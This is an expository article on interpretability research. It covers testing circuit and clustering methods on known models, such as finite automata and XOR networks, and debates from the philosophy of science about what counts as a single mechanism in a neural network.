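Snikkers and colleagues measured susceptibilities on programs whose every step is known, which makes the test unusually precise. The programs are finite automata, simple Turing machines that read a string from left to right and change only their internal state. Each machine had to accept strings of As and Bs that contain an A, and strings of 0s and 1s that contain a 0.

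Each machine has a start state, two intermediate states, an accepting state and a rejecting state. A table gives the next state for each pair of symbol and current state. To measure susceptibilities, the researchers made each of the table's 15 free entries slightly random, much as SGLD makes small changes to a network's weights. They then measured how each entry responds to each of 28 test strings, which gives a 28 by 15 matrix of susceptibilities for every machine.

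Machines can solve the problem in different ways. One machine stays in the start state while it reads Bs, moves to the first intermediate state when it reads an A, and moves to the second if the string ends without an A. Accepted and rejected strings pass through separate intermediate states. Another machine might move to the second state at the first B and still accept the string if an A follows, so accepted and rejected strings both pass through that state.

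Snikkers and colleagues proved that this difference affects the susceptibilities. If the paths are separate, two blocks of the table have rank at most 2, so every row in a block is a weighted sum of the same two patterns. One block contains the responses of the accepting side's entries to rejected strings, and the other contains the responses of the rejecting side's entries to accepted strings.

They then estimated susceptibilities for 38,019 machines that answer all 28 strings correctly. All the machines with separate paths had low-rank blocks, as the theorem requires, and all the others exceeded the rank limit, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

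Swapping A with 0 and B with 1 throughout a machine's table also moved the machine close to its mirror-image position in a plot of the second and third principal components. The median distance from the exact mirror position was 0.06, compared with 1.42 between random pairs of machines.

This partly answers the concern that susceptibility clusters reflect the text more than the model. Every machine had the same strings and correct answers, so any differences between machines must come from how they work. However, the main analysis groups machines, whereas the language-model experiments group samples within a single network. When the researchers plotted the 28 strings for individual machines, one of the two main directions tended to follow string length. They say a firm conclusion would need more strings.

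Although the researchers knew every program in full, they did some of the interpretation after seeing the clusters. They found a set of rules about the machines' tables that matched the smaller clusters "through trial-and-error". Anyone can check the tables to confirm that the rules are true of the machines, but other rules might have fitted the clusters too.

### What researchers have tested so far

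The table below summarises how researchers have tested the main methods against known answers:

| Method | Known answers | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient clustering | 500 parity subtasks | Average similarity and the slope of cluster sizes |
| Feature circuits for clusters of raw text | None, apparently | – |
| Grouping by attribution | Mixtures of known tasks in language models | Whether each group contained one task |
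| POLCA | Digits and carries in addition | Share of carries in the best cluster |
| Susceptibilities | A known induction circuit and 38,019 automata | Links to known heads, and the rank of blocks |
| Parameter decomposition | Small networks with expected components | Similarity to the expected weights |

No two methods were given the same test, so these results can't show which method works best. Only the tests in the last two rows compare a method's output with known internals. Multitask sparse parity would be an obvious common test for methods that group samples. It takes fairly little compute, since Michaud and colleagues trained each network in one to four hours on a single graphics processor.

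Methods that work on small networks have had mixed results on language models. Parameter decomposition recovered the components of toy models almost perfectly but gave much less consistent results on a language model. Nobody can check POLCA's English clusters against known skills.

Toy tests have been more useful for finding faults. The wrong slope on sparse parity gave reason for caution about measuring cluster sizes in text. A toy network with an identity matrix exposed a failure of the first parameter decomposition method. A method that fails when skills are simple and separate is unlikely to do better on text, where most samples seem to depend on several skills.

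The biggest gap is the lack of a model with many skills planted in known locations. The InterpBench training method could in principle produce one by teaching a single transformer to follow several programs that share some steps. Researchers could then give a discovery method a mix of unlabeled inputs and check the groups and components it returns against the planted skills and their locations.

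## What counts as one mechanism when no behaviour defines it

When experimenters plant skills in a network, they decide where one skill ends and the next begins. Nobody has made that decision for an ordinary language model, which may not contain such boundaries. Since the 1990s, philosophers of science have debated what makes something one mechanism, mostly with biology in mind. Their usual answer depends on a behaviour, but task-agnostic methods try to find mechanisms without specifying one.

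### Mechanisms are for something

In 1996, Stuart Glennan defined a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts. In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) lists these definitions and several others. It also gives a minimal definition that philosophers have broadly adopted, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon is a set of parts whose activities and interactions are responsible for it.

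On all these accounts, a mechanism is a mechanism for some phenomenon, a principle known as Glennan's Law. Only what is relevant to that phenomenon belongs to the mechanism. For example, the heart's pumping is part of the mechanism that circulates blood, but the sound it makes is not.

In 2007, Craver proposed a test of relevance called mutual manipulability. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* explains that a component belongs to a mechanism if it is part of the system, changing the component changes the phenomenon, and changing the phenomenon changes the component. Circuit discovery with contrastive pairs comes close to this test. In the attribution score (z′ − z) · ∇L, the first factor corresponds to changing the phenomenon and the second to changing the component. Zero ablation changes only the component, because nothing switches the phenomenon off.

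Critics object that the test seems to require changing a whole and its part independently, which nobody can do. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, describes a related charge, that the test uses a theory of causation to explain a relation that is not supposed to be causal. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich replied that the experiments are evidence of relevance, and that a part is relevant if it lies causally between the mechanism's input and output. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, is still comparing proposals for a replacement. Craver, Glennan and Povich's version suits a transformer, because researchers can intervene on anything between the prompt and the prediction. But nearly every component lies between some prompt and its prediction, so researchers still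 have to specify which predictions they mean.

### An argument that the search is ill-defined

If this account is right, discovery without a chosen behaviour seems to be in trouble:

1. A mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon.
2. Relevance to that phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism.
3. Task-agnostic discovery does not specify a phenomenon.
4. Therefore, in task-agnostic discovery, nothing determines what belongs to a mechanism or how many mechanisms there are.

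One reply is that the third premise is mistaken, because there can be a phenomenon to explain without anyone choosing it in advance. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that researchers typically start with a phenomenon and look for its mechanism, but that studying a model's behaviour can also reveal new phenomena to explain. Clustering could reveal them too. For example, predicting "to" after certain verbs is a phenomenon even if nobody thought of it before an algorithm grouped the samples.

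A cluster can define the phenomenon if someone can describe it well enough to recognise new members. If the samples have nothing in common except that the algorithm grouped them, the phenomenon is just "whatever is in cluster 212". Its boundaries then depend on the algorithm's settings, and deciding what counts as one phenomenon becomes as hard as deciding what counts as one mechanism.

Researchers could instead take the model's prediction of text in general as the phenomenon. Parameter decomposition more or less does this, since it tries to reproduce all the model's outputs. Mechanisms can contain smaller mechanisms. A biological neuron's firing is one step in a larger process, but it has its own mechanism, in which ion channels open and close. Similarly, each part's contribution to predicting text could be the phenomenon for a smaller mechanism. But almost everything in the model is relevant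 to predicting text, so researchers need another criterion for dividing the model into parts.

The other reply is to reject the second premise and draw the boundaries from internal structure. Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its components are stronger than those between them. James Woodward's modularity condition is that one can intervene on one part of a mechanism without changing how the other parts work. Researchers can test for both properties without naming a behaviour. Parameter decomposition has a requirement similar to Woodward's, that unneeded components be removable in any combination.

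Trained networks may not be modular enough for this. In the small networks that Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark studied, how far two skills could be separated depended on the random seed. The minimal definition doesn't require modularity, so it allows mechanisms whose parts are only partly separable. Modularity also helps identify parts, but it doesn't determine which parts form one mechanism. For example, knowing that the gears in an alarm clock are separate objects isn't enough to work out which ones operate the alarm.

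Task-agnostic discovery may still be possible despite this argument, but each method needs some rule other than a behaviour to define what counts as one mechanism.

### Six rules and four hard cases

Each method implies a rule for when two samples, or two sets of samples, use the same mechanism:

- Gradients: the same small change to the weights would improve the model's predictions on both.
- Attributions: the same edges or features contribute to both predictions.
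- Two-way transfer: the circuit found on either set also works on the other.
- Learning time: the loss on both fell at the same point in training.
- Susceptibilities: the model's components would respond in the same way if either sample had more weight in the data.
- Shortest description: the model needs the same component for both.

Researchers don't necessarily accept these rules as definitions. Rai and colleagues, for instance, treat their groups as hypotheses about mechanisms. But anyone who counts the groups as mechanisms relies on such a rule.

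Four cases show how much the rules differ. The first is the cluster of number sequences, where some features copy a particular number and others add one to any number. In the second, Rai and colleagues found that a Llama circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but the circuit for adding two failed on three. The third is a pair of attention heads, either of which can do the same job if the other is missing. The last is induction, a single skill the model uses in unrelated texts.

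Table entries marked "observed" are experimental results, some from very small models. The other entries are what the rule seems to imply.

| Rule | Copying a number and adding one | Sums of two and three numbers | Two interchangeable heads | Induction in unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | One (observed) | Probably two | One | Many (observed) |
| Attributions | One, or one per number | Two (observed) | One, though the scores may miss a head | One for heads, many for neurons |
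| Two-way transfer | One, if the circuit works for new numbers | Two (observed) | One | One (observed) |
| Learning time | Two, if the model learned to copy first | Two, if it learned longer sums later | One | One, unless it learned rare words later |
| Susceptibilities | Probably one | Unclear | One | One overall pattern (observed), perhaps several clusters |
| Shortest description | Two, if the model also uses them separately | One shared part and one extra part | One, and the other head may be missing | One (observed) |

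If the model adds three numbers by adding two of them and then the third, its mechanism for adding two numbers is part of its mechanism for adding three. Only the last rule can represent this directly, because the others allow only "same" or "different".

Comparing the same circuits by attribution and by transfer can also lead to different conclusions. Makou and colleagues found 75 circuits for copying sequences in five Pythia models, varying only how common the copied words were. Circuits for rare and common words had different edges, which suggests different mechanisms under the attribution rule. But edges found only for one frequency range also helped on the others. In the four larger models, a core of edges shared by most ranges kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search within one range also gave different edges.

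Makou and colleagues conclude that the differences in structure are not evidence of different mechanisms. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised pair after another. Ablations had already confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed differences in accuracy smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, or differences between features inside a component. Even so, the results are a good reason to prefer transfer over shared edges as evidence that two mechanisms are the same.

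Interchangeable heads are a problem for both ablation and Craver's test. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compare the problem to a standard puzzle about causes. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway, so changing her throw makes no difference to whether the bottle breaks.

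Something similar happens with the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small. Patching the main heads had an average effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for their backups, so the backups looked more important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated the measurement while holding some later components at their original values, so that those components couldn't compensate. The main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Ranking the main heads above their backups is more sensible, but it doesn't settle whether a head and its backup are two mechanisms or two parts of one mechanism.

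### How finely to divide a model

Most of the rules measure how similar two samples are, but nothing determines how similar they must be to share a mechanism. Suppose the gradients of three samples point at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. Neighbouring gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.77, while the first and third have one of 0.17. If a similarity above 0.7 counts as the same mechanism, the first and second samples have the same mechanism, and so do the second and third, but the first and third don't, which is a contradiction. A clustering algorithm avoids this by drawing boundaries between samples, but the position of those boundaries depends on the number of clusters.

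Qwen's circuits for different box positions seem to be a real example. The faithfulness of the first box's circuit falls from 0.93 on its own prompts to 0.27 on prompts about the eighth box, with gradual changes in between. A researcher could count this as one mechanism that changes gradually, as two mechanisms, or as eight.

Rai and colleagues chose several of their clustering settings using scores that measure how tight and well separated the groups are. The grouping with the best scores does not necessarily match the model's mechanisms.

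Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, known as feature splitting. Depending on the researcher's settings, they find either fewer, broader features or more, narrower ones. Williams and colleagues argue that this is worrying only if there is a single correct decomposition. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) draws a comparison with neuroscience, which studies mechanisms of protein synthesis, neuron spiking and memory. These are at different levels, and researchers don't have to decide which level is the real one.

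This is a reasonable defence of having several levels, but it doesn't justify every choice of cluster number. If coarse and fine groups describe different levels of the same model, the fine groups should fit inside the coarse ones. Running k-means with 400 groups and again with 800 doesn't guarantee this. A fine group with half its samples in one coarse group and half in another would suggest that at least one grouping is wrong.

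The best evidence that a model has a natural level of detail comes from parameter decomposition, where the number of regularly used subcomponents hardly changed when many more were available. This evidence is limited because the number still depends on the training penalties and on the choice to make each subcomponent rank-one.

### Samples that use several mechanisms

Methods that put every sample in exactly one group can also miscount mechanisms, even if they get the level of detail right, because one prediction can use several mechanisms. Suppose a model has ten mechanisms and every prediction uses three of them. There are 120 ways to choose three from ten, so a method that perfectly separated samples by the mechanisms they use would return 120 groups, with each mechanism spread over 36 of them. A researcher who counted the groups would overestimate the number of mechanisms by a factor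 of twelve. With fewer groups, the method would have to combine samples that use different sets of mechanisms.

The obvious solution is to let each sample belong to several groups, as POLCA, L3D and parameter decomposition effectively do. The ten mechanisms would then appear as ten overlapping groups.

Overlapping groups still don't explain how mechanisms work together. Philosophers distinguish an aggregate, such as a pile of sand, whose weight is the sum of the grains' weights, from an organised system, whose parts interact to do something none could do alone. Adding up attribution scores treats a network as an aggregate, which is wrong when two heads are interchangeable. Removing either head may have little effect, but removing both has a large effect.

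Measuring every interaction isn't practical. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million groups of three. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a method that learns which sets are worth testing. It samples large sets of heads first, then smaller ones, and favours heads from sets with strong effects. But it needs a chosen task and pairs of prompts. Without them, researchers would have to look for interactions across all the model's predictions, which would be much harder.

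### Many explanations for one network

Even with a chosen behaviour, there may be no single correct circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether circuits are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation meets a given standard. To test this, they trained a network small enough that they could list almost every candidate. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, and it computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

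A network can compute XOR from simpler operations in several ways. One is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and output 1 if the first check is true and the second is false. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check is true. When both inputs are 1, both checks are true in the first procedure and false in the second. The output is 0 either way, but the procedures are different accounts of what happens inside the network.

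Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They found 85, and each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

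The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit interpretations was 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five. Networks trained on several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, though the number no longer clearly fell after four functions. A language model has far more neurons and learns far more tasks, so these results don't show whether its mechanisms would be easier or harder to identify. XOR is also an unusually easy test to pass, because it has only four input combinations on which a wrong explanation could fail.

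In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in GPT-2. They mainly studied sheaves, their term for circuits that can do a task with every other edge set to zero. Their method finds one sheaf, then searches for another while penalising reuse of the first one's edges.

On the indirect-object task, this gave two sheaves with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both produced the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. When Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times, only 11 edges appeared in every sheaf. They argue that the model has many different mechanisms for the task, all active at once. These would differ from backup heads, which take over only when others fail.

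There are good reasons to doubt that the two sheaves are separate mechanisms. Removing the first leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges in place, so the second should still be able to do most of the work. Yet accuracy falls to 46%, about what guessing would give. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the rest of the model interferes with the second sheaf. (The search also rewarded sheaves whose removal breaks the task, so this result is partly by design.)

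Twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, but these share 11. With those 11 edges alone, the model still chose the right name more than 90% of the time, and three of them were enough for 86.7%. In the full model, removing any one of these three had almost no effect, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. These results are compatible with a common core that has some redundancy, even though no single edge is indispensable.

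When Chen and colleagues excluded the three edges from the search, they could no longer find a good sheaf for the whole task, but they could find good sheaves when they treated prompts with the indirect object first and prompts with it second as separate tasks. This fits the evidence from prompt-specific circuits that GPT-2 handles the two name orders differently. Some of the non-uniqueness may therefore arise because the task combines two phenomena, which is a problem with choosing the task as well as with finding the mechanism.

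Chen and colleagues explain non-uniqueness by treating the model's decision roughly as a sum of contributions from many edges. Suppose four edges add 3, 2, 2 and 1 to the logit difference, and a circuit passes if its total is above 2.5. The first edge passes alone, and so do the second and fourth together, although these two circuits share no edges. A model with thousands of edges has vastly more such combinations. But the full model uses all four edges at once, so one could just as well say that it has one mechanism spread over many edges, and that a circuit needs only some of them to pass.

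A stricter test reduces the number of alternatives. With Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep, the least similar circuits for the indirect-object task shared 6.4% of their edges when the goal was to choose the right name, compared with 34% when the goal was to reproduce the model's probabilities for every token. This is encouraging for task-agnostic methods, whose natural goal is to reproduce the whole output, although 34% overlap is still far from a unique answer.

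### Realist, pragmatic and pluralist answers

A realist thinks a trained network has its own division into mechanisms, whether or not anyone finds it. Sharkey and colleagues describe this hope as "carving neural networks at their joints", and the quanta hypothesis depends on a similar view. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes a similar idea in its definition of the field, which covers only explanations that are causal and "ontic", meaning they refer to things that really exist in the model.

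The best evidence for realism would be agreement between methods that start from different information. For example, samples in the same susceptibility cluster should mostly need the same parameter components. Separately trained models might also develop the same mechanisms. Trott studied attention heads that focus on the previous token, across nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia. These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in every run, though their layers varied more than their timing. This shows that a function can develop reliably, but Trott had defined the function beforehand. The low similarity between repeated decompositions of one language model counts against realism, at least about individual subcomponents.

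Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view, which they trace to philosophers such as Bas van Fraassen. On this view, an explanation has to help people predict or control the model, but it doesn't have to be the only correct one. Successful interventions on new text, such as swapping the output directions for "np" and "pd", would therefore support a decomposition even if others exist.

However, pragmatists need better tests than faithfulness. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran circuit discovery methods with 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits of the same size from the same method. The more faithful circuit sometimes did worse on held-out examples, by an average of 11.75 percentage points in one set of such cases. Whether a circuit is unique can also matter in practice, because someone who removes it to prevent a behaviour needs to know whether the model can produce that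 behaviour another way.

Williams and colleagues favour pluralism, the view that several decompositions can be right for different purposes. Gradients might be the best guide to which predictions will improve together in training, while parameter components might be best for editing the model. Pluralism would gain support if each decomposition worked best for a different purpose and researchers could explain how the different sets of parts relate. If one decomposition were best for every purpose, there would be little reason to keep the others.

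But pluralism doesn't account for the XOR results. Méloux and colleagues fixed both the purpose and the kind of explanation, and still found thousands of conflicting explanations of what the same neurons compute. They suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation has to cover all the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. Applying that standard to the small XOR networks would show how many of the 45,543 interpretations meet it.
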